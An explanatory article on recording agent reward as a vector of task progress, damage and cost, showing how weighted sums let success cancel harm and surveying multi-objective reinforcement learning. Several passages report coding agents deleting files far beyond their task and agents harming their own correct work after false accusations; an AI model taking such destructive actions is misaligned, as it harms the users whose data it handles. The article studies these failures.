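# Recording reward as a vector: keeping task success, damage and cost apart

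## Rewards, returns and side effects: the basics

A reward vector is a list of scores for one stretch of an agent's behaviour, one for each thing that matters about it. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In the textbook version, that reward is a single number. This is enough for a program that plays checkers, since winning is all anyone wants from it. But a program that works on a company's files can finish its task and damage something else along the way, so whoever trains or audits it has to choose between recording one overall number and recording several.

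The agent is the program, and the environment is what it acts on. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and a formula that the designers wrote produces a reward. A robot that collects empty cans might get +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. Many tasks divide naturally into episodes, such as one game or one request from a user. When one episode ends, the next starts afresh.

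The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. A robot that picks up five cans and then strands itself has a return of 2, and so has a robot that picks up two cans and drives home. Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later than another counts for about 35% as much.

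A policy is the agent's rule for acting. It gives the probability of each possible action in every state. The value of a policy is the return it earns on average. Learning algorithms differ in how they search for a high-value policy, but broadly, they let the agent act, look at the returns, and shift the policy towards the actions that higher returns followed. The reward steers this process. If deleting a colleague's folder doesn't change the reward, the reward does nothing to discourage the deletion. If the designers also reward speed, the reward may well favour deletion, since it can be the faster way to tidy the directory.

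### From one reward to several

The standard mathematical model of all this is the Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, so that the earlier history adds nothing. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, write the multi-objective version as a list of six items:

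- S, the set of states
- A, the set of actions
- T, the probability of each next state, given a state and an action
- γ, the discount factor
- μ, the probabilities of the starting states
- **R**, the reward function, which returns d numbers at every step, with d at least 2

Only the last item differs from the ordinary model, where d is 1. The agent still takes one action at a time in one world, and the d numbers all measure the same event.

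When reward is a vector, returns and values are vectors too, because each component is summed separately. Suppose an agent has three scores: how much of the job it did, how much damage it caused and how much it spent. It scores (0.5, 0, 0.1) in the first half of an episode and (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) in the second. Without discounting, the return is (1, 0.5, 0.2). The job is complete, and the damage is still visible in the second component.

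Hayes and colleagues illustrate the benefit of separate axes with a household robot that smashes a vase. The owner wants to know why it did not swerve. If the robot learned from a single number, the best available explanation is that swerving would have lowered the expected value by 3.451. With separate axes, the explanation could be that swerving would have brought the risk to the vase close to zero but raised the risk of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner could then see two possible faults. The robot may have overestimated the risk to the dog, or the designers may have given too much weight to avoiding a gentle bump and too little to saving the vase. These faults need different fixes, and the single figure of 3.451 does not show which one occurred.

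### Goal progress, damage and cost

How many axes to keep depends on the task. Three are enough for most of what follows.

Goal progress records how much of the assigned task the agent did, from 0 for nothing to 1 for all of it.

The penalty, or damage, records harm and rule violations, and a larger number is worse. Much of it consists of side effects, which are changes to the world that the task did not require and that someone minds. When an agent moves a file, it also alters an entry in a system log. The task did not strictly require that change, but it doesn't count as a side effect because hardly anybody will mind it. Deleting duplicates changes the world a great deal, but it isn't a side effect if the agent was told to delete them.

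Cost records the resources the agent spent: time, money, energy or computation. Here too a larger number is worse.

Recent benchmarks for language-model agents (programs in which a language model operates software tools) have begun to separate the first two axes, goal progress and damage. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) covers coding agents with command-line access. It uses the term "harmful success" for cases where an agent completes a harmless request but, without having been attacked, also deletes unrelated files, weakens access controls or corrupts data. The paper argues that this kind of failure deserves particular attention because the visible success may reassure users, who then have no reason to look for the harm. It adds that earlier evaluations mostly measured whether harm occurred and often could not establish whether the agent had also done the job. Such evaluations record damage without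 goal progress, whereas the usual benchmark does the reverse.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) instead defines "collateral damage" as anything an agent writes, during ordinary work, outside what the user authorised. A program can check permission more easily than whether somebody minds, and the paper's benchmark of 201 tasks scores both the goal and the collateral damage by fixed rules. This requires longer task descriptions. A normal benchmark can state only the desired end result, but this one also has to specify which object the agent may edit, which fields may change, and whether it may send anyone a notification. The two definitions can also give different results, because a user may authorise a deletion that a colleague minds very much.

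*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) provides a precedent for the scale. It studies agents that damage their own correct work after a user falsely accuses them of an error, and it scores the harm from 0 to 1. After each run, the evaluators replay a fixed set of later events on the state the agent left behind, and the score is the fraction of those events that fail. Other ways of measuring side effects have their own problems and need a separate section.

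The word "cost" has more than one meaning in research on safe reinforcement learning. Much of that research uses the constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises its reward while keeping other quantities, called "costs", under fixed limits. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), for instance, the reward measures task performance and the cost measures safety, so its cost corresponds to the damage axis. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more broadly. Its cost functions, also called "penalty functions", may represent unsafe behaviour or resource use. A reader who meets "low cost" in such a paper therefore has to check whether the agent did little harm or used few resources. In the sections that follow, "cost" always means resources spent, and harm is called "penalty" or "damage".

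### Five episodes in a file store

A company asks an agent to tidy its file store by putting each of a named set of documents in its proper folder. The store also holds many other files, which the agent has no reason to remove. Goal progress is the fraction of the named documents that end up in the right folder. Damage is the fraction of the other files that are gone at the end. Cost is the fraction of the job's budget that the agent used.

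| Episode | What happened | Goal progress | Damage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Careful success | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Q | Careful partial work | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| R | Success, with half the other files lost | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| S | Success, with all the other files lost | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| T | Harmless failure | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

In P, the agent checks every file before touching it, puts all the documents in place and loses nothing, but the checking uses nine tenths of the budget. P is a clean success, meaning that the task is complete and no damage is recorded. In Q, the agent starts just as carefully but stops when 60% of the documents are in place. In R, it works quickly, using commands that act on whole directories. All the documents end up in the right place, but half of the other files are lost. S is the same as R, except that all the other files are lost. In T, the agent uses a fifth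 of the budget, gives up and leaves the store as it found it.

P, R and S get the same score if only goal progress is recorded. If only damage is recorded, P, Q and T get the same score, even though one of them did the job perfectly and another achieved nothing. R and S also have the same cost, so without a damage column an auditor could not distinguish losing half the files from losing all of them.

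The numbers are invented, but similar cases have been reported. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a software developer had a coding agent carry out eleven repair jobs on copies of his files, with instructions to leave the originals alone. Ten went smoothly. The eleventh involved deleting an old test copy that contained 614 "junctions", which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another place on the disk. The clean-up followed them into the live files and deleted about 55,550 files in less than two minutes, when only about 7,300 should have been deleted. Scoring this on the damage axis would also require knowing how many live files there were originally, since the 48,218 lost could be nearly all of them or a small fraction.

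The investor Nick Davidov had asked for something closer to plain tidying. In *‘I nearly had a heart attack’*, the Indian Express reported his account of an agent that was organising his wife's desktop, received permission to delete temporary Office files, and deleted a folder with fifteen years of family photographs. Apple's support staff later pointed him to a feature that keeps removed files for 30 days, and he watched tens of thousands of them load again. A damage score recorded right after the episode would not have reflected this recovery. Both stories rest on the users' own online posts, so they illustrate this kind of event but are weak evidence of how common it is.

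### Comparing vectors

Unlike single numbers, two vectors often can't be ranked. For example, P did less damage than R, but R cost less. Some pairs can still be ranked without deciding which axis matters more. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every axis and better on at least one. An option is Pareto-optimal if no available option dominates it. The formal definition in Hayes and colleagues assumes that larger numbers are better on every axis, so damage and cost need a minus sign. They apply it to the values of policies, but the same comparison works for single episodes.

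Among the five episodes, R dominates S, because the two are equal on goal progress and cost and R did less damage. No other episode is dominated, so P, Q, R and T are all Pareto-optimal, even though one of them lost half the company's files. Without R, S would be Pareto-optimal too, since no other episode completed the task at such a low cost. If we drop the cost column, P is at least as good as every other episode on both remaining axes and dominates all four. Pareto-optimality is useful for ruling out options that nobody should want, but it is a poor guide to which option to choose, because each added axis gives a bad episode another chance to be best at something.

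To get a full ranking, somebody has to specify how the axes trade off. Scalarisation does this by turning the vector into one number. Hayes and colleagues call the conversion function a utility function, and note that others call it a scalarisation function. It can take many forms. For example, it can return the smallest of the scores, which favours balanced results.

The order of scoring and averaging also matters. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, distinguish between scoring each episode and then averaging the scores, and averaging the vectors and then scoring the average. Their example has two steps and two objectives. The first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and in the second step the agent chooses which of those two rewards to add. The score is the smaller of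 the two sums. An agent that takes its first reward into account can always choose the other one, finish with (4, 4) and score 4. An agent that tosses a coin for the second step finishes with (4, 4) only half the time, and otherwise with (8, 0) or (0, 8), which score 0, so its average score is 2. But its average vector is (4, 4), so averaging first gives it a score of 4, the same as the first agent.

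The same thing can happen with damage. The average damage over ten episodes is 0.1 if each episode loses a tenth of the other files, and also if nine lose nothing and one loses everything. A company that could restore a tenth of its files from backups, but could not survive losing all of them, needs a rule applied to each episode's damage before averaging. Vamplew and Foale point out that when the utility function is not a weighted sum, the best action can depend on the rewards so far in the episode, in which case the agent still needs its reward signal, or a learned substitute, after training. For the file store, that could mean a working damage meter in the live system as well as in the test environment.

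The commonest scalarisation avoids this complication. A weighted sum multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results:

total = w₁ × goal progress − w₂ × damage − w₃ × cost

A weighted sum gives the same result whether you average before or after applying the weights, which is a large part of its appeal. Hayes and colleagues require the weights to be positive and to add up to 1. The second condition doesn't limit the possible rankings, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves every ranking unchanged. Only the ratios between the weights matter. The ratio w₂/w₁ is the amount of goal progress that makes up for one unit of damage, so whoever picks the weights decides how much success makes up for harm. This allows cancellation, in which a gain on one axis offsets a loss on another.

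## How a weighted sum cancels success against damage

Suppose the company scores the five file-store episodes with a weight of 1 on goal progress, 1 on damage and 0.1 on cost:

total = goal progress − damage − 0.1 × cost

These weights look reasonable. Losing every other file counts as much as finishing the whole job, and spending the entire budget counts a tenth as much. The careful success P gets 1 − 0 − 0.09 = 0.91. The table gives the other totals and shows what happens if the company changes only the damage weight.

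| Episode | What happened | Damage weight 0.5 | Damage weight 1 | Damage weight 2 | Damage weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Careful success | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Q | Careful partial work | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| R | Success, half the other files lost | 0.73 | 0.48 | −0.02 | −0.52 |
| S | Success, all the other files lost | 0.48 | −0.02 | −1.02 | −2.02 |
| T | Harmless failure | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

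With a damage weight of 1, the destructive success S and the harmless failure T both score −0.02. In S, the point added for success and the point subtracted for destruction cancel, leaving only the 0.02 deducted from each episode for using a fifth of the budget. A log of totals contains the same entry for both, and a learning algorithm that receives only the totals gets no signal to favor T over S.

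Halving the damage weight makes the rankings worse. S rises to 0.48 and beats T by half a point. R rises to 0.73 and overtakes Q, so an agent that lost half the company's files now ranks above one that stopped at 60% of the job without breaking anything. The table also shows 0.48 twice, for losing half the files under the original weight and for losing all of them under the halved weight. A reader can therefore learn little from an old total without knowing which weights the company used at the time.

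P comes first in every column. In a 1994 survey of multiobjective optimisation, Kaisa Miettinen proved a general result behind this, that if all the weights are positive, the option with the best weighted sum is Pareto-optimal. S can therefore never outscore R. But R is Pareto-optimal too, so this result doesn't rule out much harm. P's lead also depends on the weights. P used 0.7 more of the budget than R or S, which lowers its score by 0.07 points. A damage weight below 0.14 puts R ahead of P, and one below 0.07 puts S ahead too.

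### When two episodes tie

Write Δ for the difference between two episodes on one axis. They get the same total whenever the weighted differences add up to zero:

w₁ × Δprogress − w₂ × Δdamage − w₃ × Δcost = 0

For S and T, with the original weights, this is 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 − 0.1 × 0 = 0. Different weights break this tie but create others. At a damage weight of 2, S scores well below T, but R ties with T. At a weight of 3, T ties instead with a complete success that loses a third of the other files.

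For the same reason, nobody can recover the three scores from their total, which gives only one equation for three unknowns. With a damage weight of 1, a total of 0.48 could come from R. It could also come from an agent that lost nothing and either filed half the documents using a fifth of the budget or filed 58% of them using the whole budget. If we plot episodes in a space with one dimension for each score, all the episodes with a given total lie on a plane, and the total doesn't show where on that plane an episode lies.

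Coarse scores are an exception. Suppose progress and damage are recorded only in tenths and the company ignores cost. A damage weight of 100 then gives every pair of scores its own total, because the smallest step in damage moves the total by 10 and progress can never move it by more than 1. A total of −29.4 can only mean progress of 0.6 and damage of 0.3. But this weight makes the smallest recorded damage outweigh a complete success, and the totals no longer identify the scores once they are averaged. Ten harmless failures average 0. Ten complete successes, one of which lost a tenth of the other files, have an average progress of 1 and an average damage of 0.01, so their average total is 1 − 100 × 0.01, which is also 0.

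### How large the damage weight has to be

If the company wants harmless failure to rank above destructive success, it can calculate the weight it needs. Keep the weight on progress at 1 and compare two episodes with the same cost. A full success with damage x scores 1 − w₂x before the cost term, and a harmless failure scores 0. The failure ranks higher when

w₂ > 1/x

The damage weight must exceed 1 for S, where x is 1, and 2 for R, where x is 0.5. The company needs a weight above 10 to keep one success from making up for the loss of a tenth of its other files, and above 1,000 for the loss of a thousandth.

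The damage weight must be slightly higher when costs differ, since a destructive shortcut often saves resources as well. For a harmless failure that used the whole budget, and so scored −0.1, to outscore S, the damage weight must exceed 1.08. The largest possible saving is the whole budget, worth 0.1, so a weight above 1.1/x is enough in every case.

Very large weights magnify errors in measuring damage. At a weight of 1,000, overstating damage by 0.002 takes two points off a clean success, which then ranks below doing nothing. Unless the company could measure damage extremely accurately, it would teach its agent to leave the file store alone instead of tidying it. All these thresholds also assume that the damage is certain. When it is only possible, the same weight determines how much risk of damage a success can justify.

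### When successes add up

The bound 1/x compares one success with one loss, but a working agent does many jobs. Suppose it tidies a different client's file store each time, and the company adds up the totals each month. Leaving cost aside, N completed jobs and one total loss come to N − w₂, which is positive when N is greater than w₂. With a damage weight of 10, eleven completed jobs outweigh the destruction of one client's store. With a weight of 100, it takes 101. Averaging over the jobs doesn't change this, because an average has the same sign as its sum.

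Eleven jobs with no losses would score 11 instead of 1, so the agent has no reason to destroy anything if care doesn't slow it down. But suppose that a careful agent completes 20 jobs a month, while a hasty one completes 35 and wipes out one store. At a weight of 10, the hasty agent wins by 25 to 20, and the company would need a weight above 15 to reverse the order. The weight must exceed the number of extra jobs the hasty agent completes for each store it destroys. A faster agent raises that number, so a weight that was high enough last year may be too low now, and no fixed weight is high enough for every workload.

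Research on safe reinforcement learning contains results that seem to contradict this. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves that, under its assumptions, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy is safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives a formula for such a penalty. In its model, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there for ever and receives −C at every step. Rewards elsewhere lie between r_min and r_max, and H is the largest number of steps that can pass between the point of no return and the failure itself. Safe actions always have the higher value if

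C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

The derivation compares the worst safe future with the best unsafe one. An agent that stays safe gets at least r_min at every step, while one that has passed the point of no return gets at most r_max for H steps and −C from then on. C must be large enough to make the unsafe future worth less than the safe one, and because of discounting, it must be larger when failure comes later. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 if failure comes within 10 steps, 1.7 if it can take 100 steps, and 151 if it can take 500. *Safe Value Functions* likewise finds that the threshold depends on the rewards, the discount rate and the longest possible time to failure.

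The two results don't conflict with the file-store arithmetic, because their assumptions limit the total reward from successes. Discounting caps the total value of future successes, and in the second paper an agent that fails also receives no reward afterwards. The file-store agent, however, wipes out one client's files and starts on the next client's the following morning. A designer relying on such a penalty therefore has to check that the real scoring system also stops giving reward after a disaster.

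### Units and scales

A weight's meaning depends on the units of the score it multiplies. So far, damage has been the share of the other files that the agent lost. Suppose the store holds 2,000 such files and a developer changes the log to record the number lost instead. If the damage weight stays at 1, the total for R drops from 0.48 to −999.02, which is a large enough change that somebody will notice. The developer then corrects the weight to 0.0005 per file, and every total returns to its old value.

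This second version is more dangerous because it works until the agent moves to another store. In a store with only 200 other files, destroying all of them subtracts 0.1 points, so S scores 0.88 while careful partial work scores 0.55. In a store with 40,000 other files, destroying all of them subtracts 20 points. The penalty for total loss differs by a factor of 200 between the two stores, even though the weight in the configuration file is the same.

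The designer has to decide whether to count damage in files or in shares of a store, because neither unit is simply the right one. Counting files treats the loss of 200 files as equally bad everywhere, even where those 200 are all that somebody has, while counting shares treats losing half of a small store as just as bad as losing half of a far larger one. Miettinen cites advice from 1986 that a weight should express the rate at which the decision maker would trade one objective for another, not an objective's "relative importance". A manager can dispute the claim that one completed job is worth 2,000 lost files, but not a bare statement that damage has weight 1.

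A common recommendation is to rescale the axes first. *Function-transformation methods for multi-objective optimization* (2005) advises transforming the objectives so that they have similar units and orders of magnitude, and Miettinen warns that the role of the weights may otherwise be "greatly misleading". One method she describes uses each objective's range, estimated from its best and worst values. This makes the numbers comparable, but if the range comes from the data, the effective weight also depends on the data. If a batch contains P, Q, R and T but not S, dividing each damage score by the largest in the batch raises R's damage from 0.5 to 1, and R scores −0.02, the same as T. If the batch also contains S, the largest damage is 1, so R's damage stays at 0.5 and R scores 0.48, half a point higher, because another episode was worse. A range fixed in advance, such as "no files" to "all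 files", avoids this.

Overlapping axes can also change the effective weight of an outcome. If one column counts deleted files and another counts breaches of a rule against deletion, the sum penalizes every deletion twice. Miettinen notes that when objectives are correlated, weights that seem good can give poor results and weights that seem bad can give good ones.

### Compromises that no weights select

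Even a designer who has dealt with the units and chosen the weights with care may find that some options are out of reach. To see why, replace damage with safety, defined as 1 − damage, so that larger numbers are better on both axes. Ignore cost, and suppose that the agent has three ways to act:

- finish the job and destroy all the other files: (1, 0)
- do nothing: (0, 1)
- compromise: (0.45, 0.45)

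None of the three dominates another, so all are Pareto-optimal. A company would choose the compromise over either extreme if it urgently needed some of the documents in place and could rebuild its store from 45% of the files but not from none.

No weighted sum will rank a compromise that scores 0.45 on both progress and safety above two extremes that each score 1 on one and 0 on the other. If progress has a weight of a and safety has a weight of 1 − a, the extremes have weighted scores of a and 1 − a. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more, while the compromise scores 0.45a + 0.45(1 − a), which is 0.45 whatever a is.

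In the earlier notation, the best option changes at a damage weight of 1, where S and T tied. Finishing the job and destroying everything scores best below that weight, and doing nothing scores best above it. At 1, both extremes score 0 and the compromise scores −0.1. A designer who adjusts the weight in small steps, hoping for moderate behaviour, will see the agent jump from one extreme to the other. Hayes and colleagues give a milder warning. Engineers often train an agent, look at what it does, change the reward and try again, but the relation between weights and results can be non-linear. For instance, doubling the reward for a power plant's output need not double the output.

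On a plot of progress against safety, the two scores add up to 1 everywhere on the straight line between the two extremes. The compromise's scores add up to 0.9, so it lies below this line, in a dent, or concave stretch, in the Pareto front (the set of Pareto-optimal points). No choice of weights selects an option below the line, because one of the extremes always has a higher weighted sum. If the compromise were (0.55, 0.55), it would lie above the line, and equal weights would select it.

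Researchers in optimisation knew about this long before it became an issue in machine learning. Miettinen traces the weighting method to papers by Gass and Saaty in 1955 and Zadeh in 1963, and credits Geoffrion, in 1968, with basic theorems about which solutions it finds. In her account, the method can reach every Pareto-optimal solution if the problem is convex, meaning the Pareto front has no dents, but otherwise misses those in the "hollow". *Defectiveness of weighting method in multicriterion optimization of structures* (1985) used trusses as examples. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, already called the limitation well known and gave a geometrical argument for it. Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008), in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, brought the point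 to reinforcement learning, with three test problems whose Pareto fronts were known. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) still describes linear scalarisations as by far the most popular kind for decision problems with several objectives.

Experimental results are consistent with the geometry. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) used a game in which a submarine looks for treasure. More valuable treasures lie farther away, and each step loses a point. The game has ten Pareto-optimal solutions on a concave front. They trained a learning algorithm with eleven different pairs of weights, for 400,000 steps each, and repeated the experiment ten times. The weighted sum found only two of the ten solutions, the nearest treasure and the farthest. With discounting, the nearest was worth 1 for a time penalty of 1, and the farthest was worth 18.61 for a penalty of 8.64.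 One treasure in between was worth 13.71 for a penalty of 8.33, but it would have needed a penalty of about 6.5 to lie on the straight line between those two. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) reports the same pattern for an artificial problem with a concave front, where 100 runs with weighted sums produced only extreme solutions.

Other ways of combining the scores can find solutions in the dent. Chebyshev scalarisation measures how far each score falls short of its ideal value, multiplies the shortfalls by weights and uses only the largest. With an ideal of (1, 1) and equal weights, each extreme falls short by 1 on one axis and the compromise by 0.55 on both, so the compromise wins. In practice the improvement can be modest. In the submarine game, Shah and Jeewa found three solutions with this rule instead of two. In a second game, with three objectives and an unknown front, the weighted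 sum found more solutions than the Chebyshev rule. A method that keeps the vectors and compares them directly found nine of the ten treasures, but it couldn't handle the larger number of states in the second game. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) tested a smoothed version of the Chebyshev rule and found it more robust than weighted sums on fronts with dents, though it still had difficulty when the front also had gaps.

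Weighted sums can be awkward even when the front has no dent. Das and Dennis point out that evenly spaced weights often give very unevenly spaced solutions, because each weight selects the point where the front has a particular slope. Suppose safety is 1 − 0.5p − 0.1p², where p is progress from 0 to 1. This front has no dent, so each point on it has weights that select it, but its slope only varies between −0.5 and −0.7. If a designer tries progress weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, with the remainder on safety, the first four select no progress and the last six select full progress. Only the weight of 0.4 gives anything in between, with progress of about 0.83. Someone looking at these eleven results could easily conclude that the agent had hardly any intermediate options.

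### Mixing the extremes

The result about dents applies only to single options, or to policies that always act the same way in the same situation. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* states that linear scalarisation can't find deterministic policies whose expected returns lie in concave regions of the front. But an agent may also be able to choose at random. If it tosses a coin before each job to decide whether to finish the job and destroy everything or to do nothing, its average scores are (0.5, 0.5). This beats the compromise on both axes, so the compromise is no longer Pareto-optimal when policies are compared by their average results.

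*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that, when policies may be random, the average returns they can achieve form a convex shape with flat sides, so randomising fills in any dents. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) uses a related result to argue that linear weights are then sufficient, because every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some choice of weights. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, with K objectives, a mixture of at most K deterministic policies is enough to optimise any score of the averages that always improves when any one objective does.

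However, an agent can be optimal for some choice of weights without scoring higher than the alternatives. The coin-tossing agent is optimal only when progress and safety have equal weights, and then it scores 0.5, the same as either extreme. The weighted sum therefore gives a learning algorithm no reason to toss the coin instead of destroying the files every time. Even if the agent does toss the coin, it takes one extreme or the other on each job, never a compromise.

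## Whether one number can be enough

Weighted sums have problems, but some other single number might still be enough. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 what is now called the reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of one reward signal. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), including Sutton, went further and argued that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. They used a single number for reward and argued that it can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They knew that other researchers study problems with several objectives, but regarded these as special cases of the general problem of maximising one cumulative reward.

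Vamplew, Smith and colleagues disagree in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). They argue that linear weights miss some solutions, such as the compromise in the dent, and that no single number can represent certain priority orders. On generality, they reply that the vector problem is the general one, because a single reward is a vector of length one. They add that an agent that has seen only totals has no basis for adapting when priorities change, and that separate objectives let people review the agent's decisions and get explanations of them.

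The dispute about generality doesn't settle much, because each side is right in its own sense. A method that handles any number of rewards also handles one, and a formula that turns the vector into a number reduces the vector problem to a problem with one reward. The harder questions are when such a formula exists and what its users lose if they keep only the result.

### The case for one number

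However many scores an agent has for each option, it must in the end choose one option. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a single number is enough for this. Their theory concerns preferences between gambles, since an agent rarely knows exactly what its actions will lead to. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, restate the four axioms, which for the file store come to this:

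- Completeness: given any two gambles, the company prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers P to Q and Q to R, it prefers P to R.
- Independence: if it prefers Q to R, it also prefers a coin toss between Q and T to a coin toss between R and T, and likewise for any other odds and any other third outcome.
- Continuity: if it prefers P to Q and Q to S, there is some probability p at which getting P with probability p, and S otherwise, is exactly as good as getting Q for certain.

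The company's preferences satisfy all four conditions exactly when each outcome can be assigned a number, called its utility, so that the company always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility.

The continuity axiom also provides a way to find the numbers. The clean success P is given a utility of 1 and the destructive success S a utility of 0. For each other outcome, the company then states the smallest chance of P, with S otherwise, that it would accept instead. If it would swap the harmless failure T only for at least an 80% chance of P, then T has a utility of 0.8. If the same method gives 0.9 for careful partial work and 0.3 for R, the success that lost half the other files, then a coin toss between those two has a utility of 0.6, and the company would prefer the harmless failure.

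These utilities are not a weighted sum of the scores. If we ignore cost, losing the first half of the other files lowers utility by 0.7 and losing the second half lowers it by only 0.3, whereas a fixed damage weight would subtract the same amount for each half. The objection to linear weights therefore doesn't apply to utilities in general. For instance, multiplying progress by safety selects the compromise that scored 0.45 on both, which no weighted sum could select. The compromise gets 0.2025, while each extreme gets 0. Tossing a coin between the extremes also gets 0, because the company scores each episode before averaging.

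Two other arguments by Vamplew and colleagues also do not rule out a number of this kind. The first is that animals have many drives, such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain, whose importance varies with the situation. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) criticizes the reward hypothesis but concedes that having many drives does not refute it. A fixed function can combine the drives, and if their weights depend on the situation, the state description can include whatever they depend on. The second argument concerns an example from Silver and colleagues, in which an agent earns +1 for every round pebble it collects and might develop tools, technologies and even a company to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues compare it to the hypothetical machine that consumes all available resources to make paperclips. The comparison is fair, but the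 fault is that the reward counts only pebbles, and a vector without a damage axis would be just as dangerous.

The axioms are open to challenge, though. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis rules out goals that cannot be compared. The completeness axiom requires a person to prefer one of any two outcomes or be indifferent between them. But a manager may be unable to say whether losing a family's photographs is worse than leaking a client's contract. This differs from indifference, because a small improvement to one outcome would settle the matter for an indifferent person but may well not settle it for the manager.

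### Why a strict priority breaks continuity

The dispute over priority orders is about the continuity axiom. Suppose the company prefers a clean success to a harmless failure, but thinks that no success can justify any risk of losing a client's whole store. It is offered a gamble that gives the clean success P with probability p and the destructive success S otherwise. At p = 1 the company prefers the gamble to the harmless failure, because P is certain. At p = 0.999999 there is a one-in-a-million chance of total loss, so it prefers the harmless failure, as it does at every other p below 1. No value of p makes the company indifferent between the two, so no single utility can represent its preferences.

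*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) calls this preference "Safety First" and builds on a theorem that Melvin Hausner published in 1954. Hausner kept the other three axioms, dropped continuity, and proved that utilities still exist but may have to be vectors. These vectors are ordered lexicographically, meaning that a later entry matters only when all earlier entries are tied. The paper shows that two entries are enough when there is one unacceptable outcome and continuity holds among the rest. A safe outcome gets (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility, and the unacceptable outcome gets (−1, 0). When the agent averages these vectors over a gamble, the first entry becomes minus the probability of the unacceptable outcome, so the agent picks the option with the lowest such probability and considers ordinary utility only when the probabilities are exactly equal.

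Probably few companies want this. Almost any job carries some risk of total loss, and two methods will rarely carry exactly the same risk, so progress would hardly ever affect the choice. The company would prefer a method that never finishes a job to one that always does if the first were safer by one chance in a trillion. Yet it presumably accepts a small risk to the store whenever it installs software updates. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where no trade-off is acceptable, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

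Limits on average damage cause a different problem. Suppose the company wants the most progress it can get with average damage of at most 0.25. It prefers careful partial work, with progress of 0.6 and no damage, to R, whose damage of 0.5 is over the limit. Now mix each option with an equal chance of a harmless failure. The gamble with careful work has average progress of 0.3 and no damage, while the gamble with R has average progress of 0.5 and average damage of 0.25. Both are within the limit, so the company now prefers the gamble with R because it has more average progress. This violates independence, and Bowling and colleagues give a similar example to show that constrained problems do not always fit the reward hypothesis. The violation can be seen as a weakness of the hypothesis or as a reason to distrust limits on averages.

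### When a large weight is enough

A designer who wants safety to come first may hope that a very large damage weight will have the same effect. Sometimes it does. Suppose that outcomes are certain, that the company compares damage first and uses progress only to break ties, and that cost doesn't matter. Let δ be the smallest gap between two different damage scores, and M the largest possible difference in progress. With a weight of 1 on progress, the weighted sum gives exactly the same ranking whenever

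w₂ > M/δ

This extends the earlier bound of 1/x to every pair of episodes, since the less damaging one gains at least w₂ × δ and can lose at most M. If two episodes do equal damage, the one with more progress ranks higher. Among the five file-store episodes, damage is 0, 0.5 or 1, so δ is 0.5 and any weight above 2 is enough. In the earlier table, a weight of 3 ranks the three harmless episodes first, by progress, followed by R and then S. If the store holds 2,000 other files and the agent can lose any number of them, δ is 1/2,000 and the weight must exceed 2,000.

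With finitely many sure outcomes, some weight is always large enough. If damage can take any value between 0 and 1, no weight is large enough, because two damage scores can be closer together than any δ the designer chose. Any other formula would also fail, because it would have to give each level of damage its own range of totals, from no progress to full progress, and these ranges could not overlap. Each range would contain at least one rational number (a ratio of two whole numbers) that was in no other range. But there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are rational numbers, so there are too few rational numbers for every level of damage to have its own.

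Files come in whole numbers, so that problem need not arise in a real log. Gambles are harder to avoid. Suppose a method gives a clean success with probability 1 − ε and a success that destroys all the other files with probability ε. Leaving cost aside, its expected total is 1 − w₂ε, and harmless failure scores 0. The method scores higher whenever ε is below 1/w₂, the indifference point at which the two score the same. With a weight of 1,000,000, the company accepts any risk below one in a million in return for a full success. Under a strict priority it would accept no risk at all, so no finite weight can reproduce that priority, even with only three possible outcomes.

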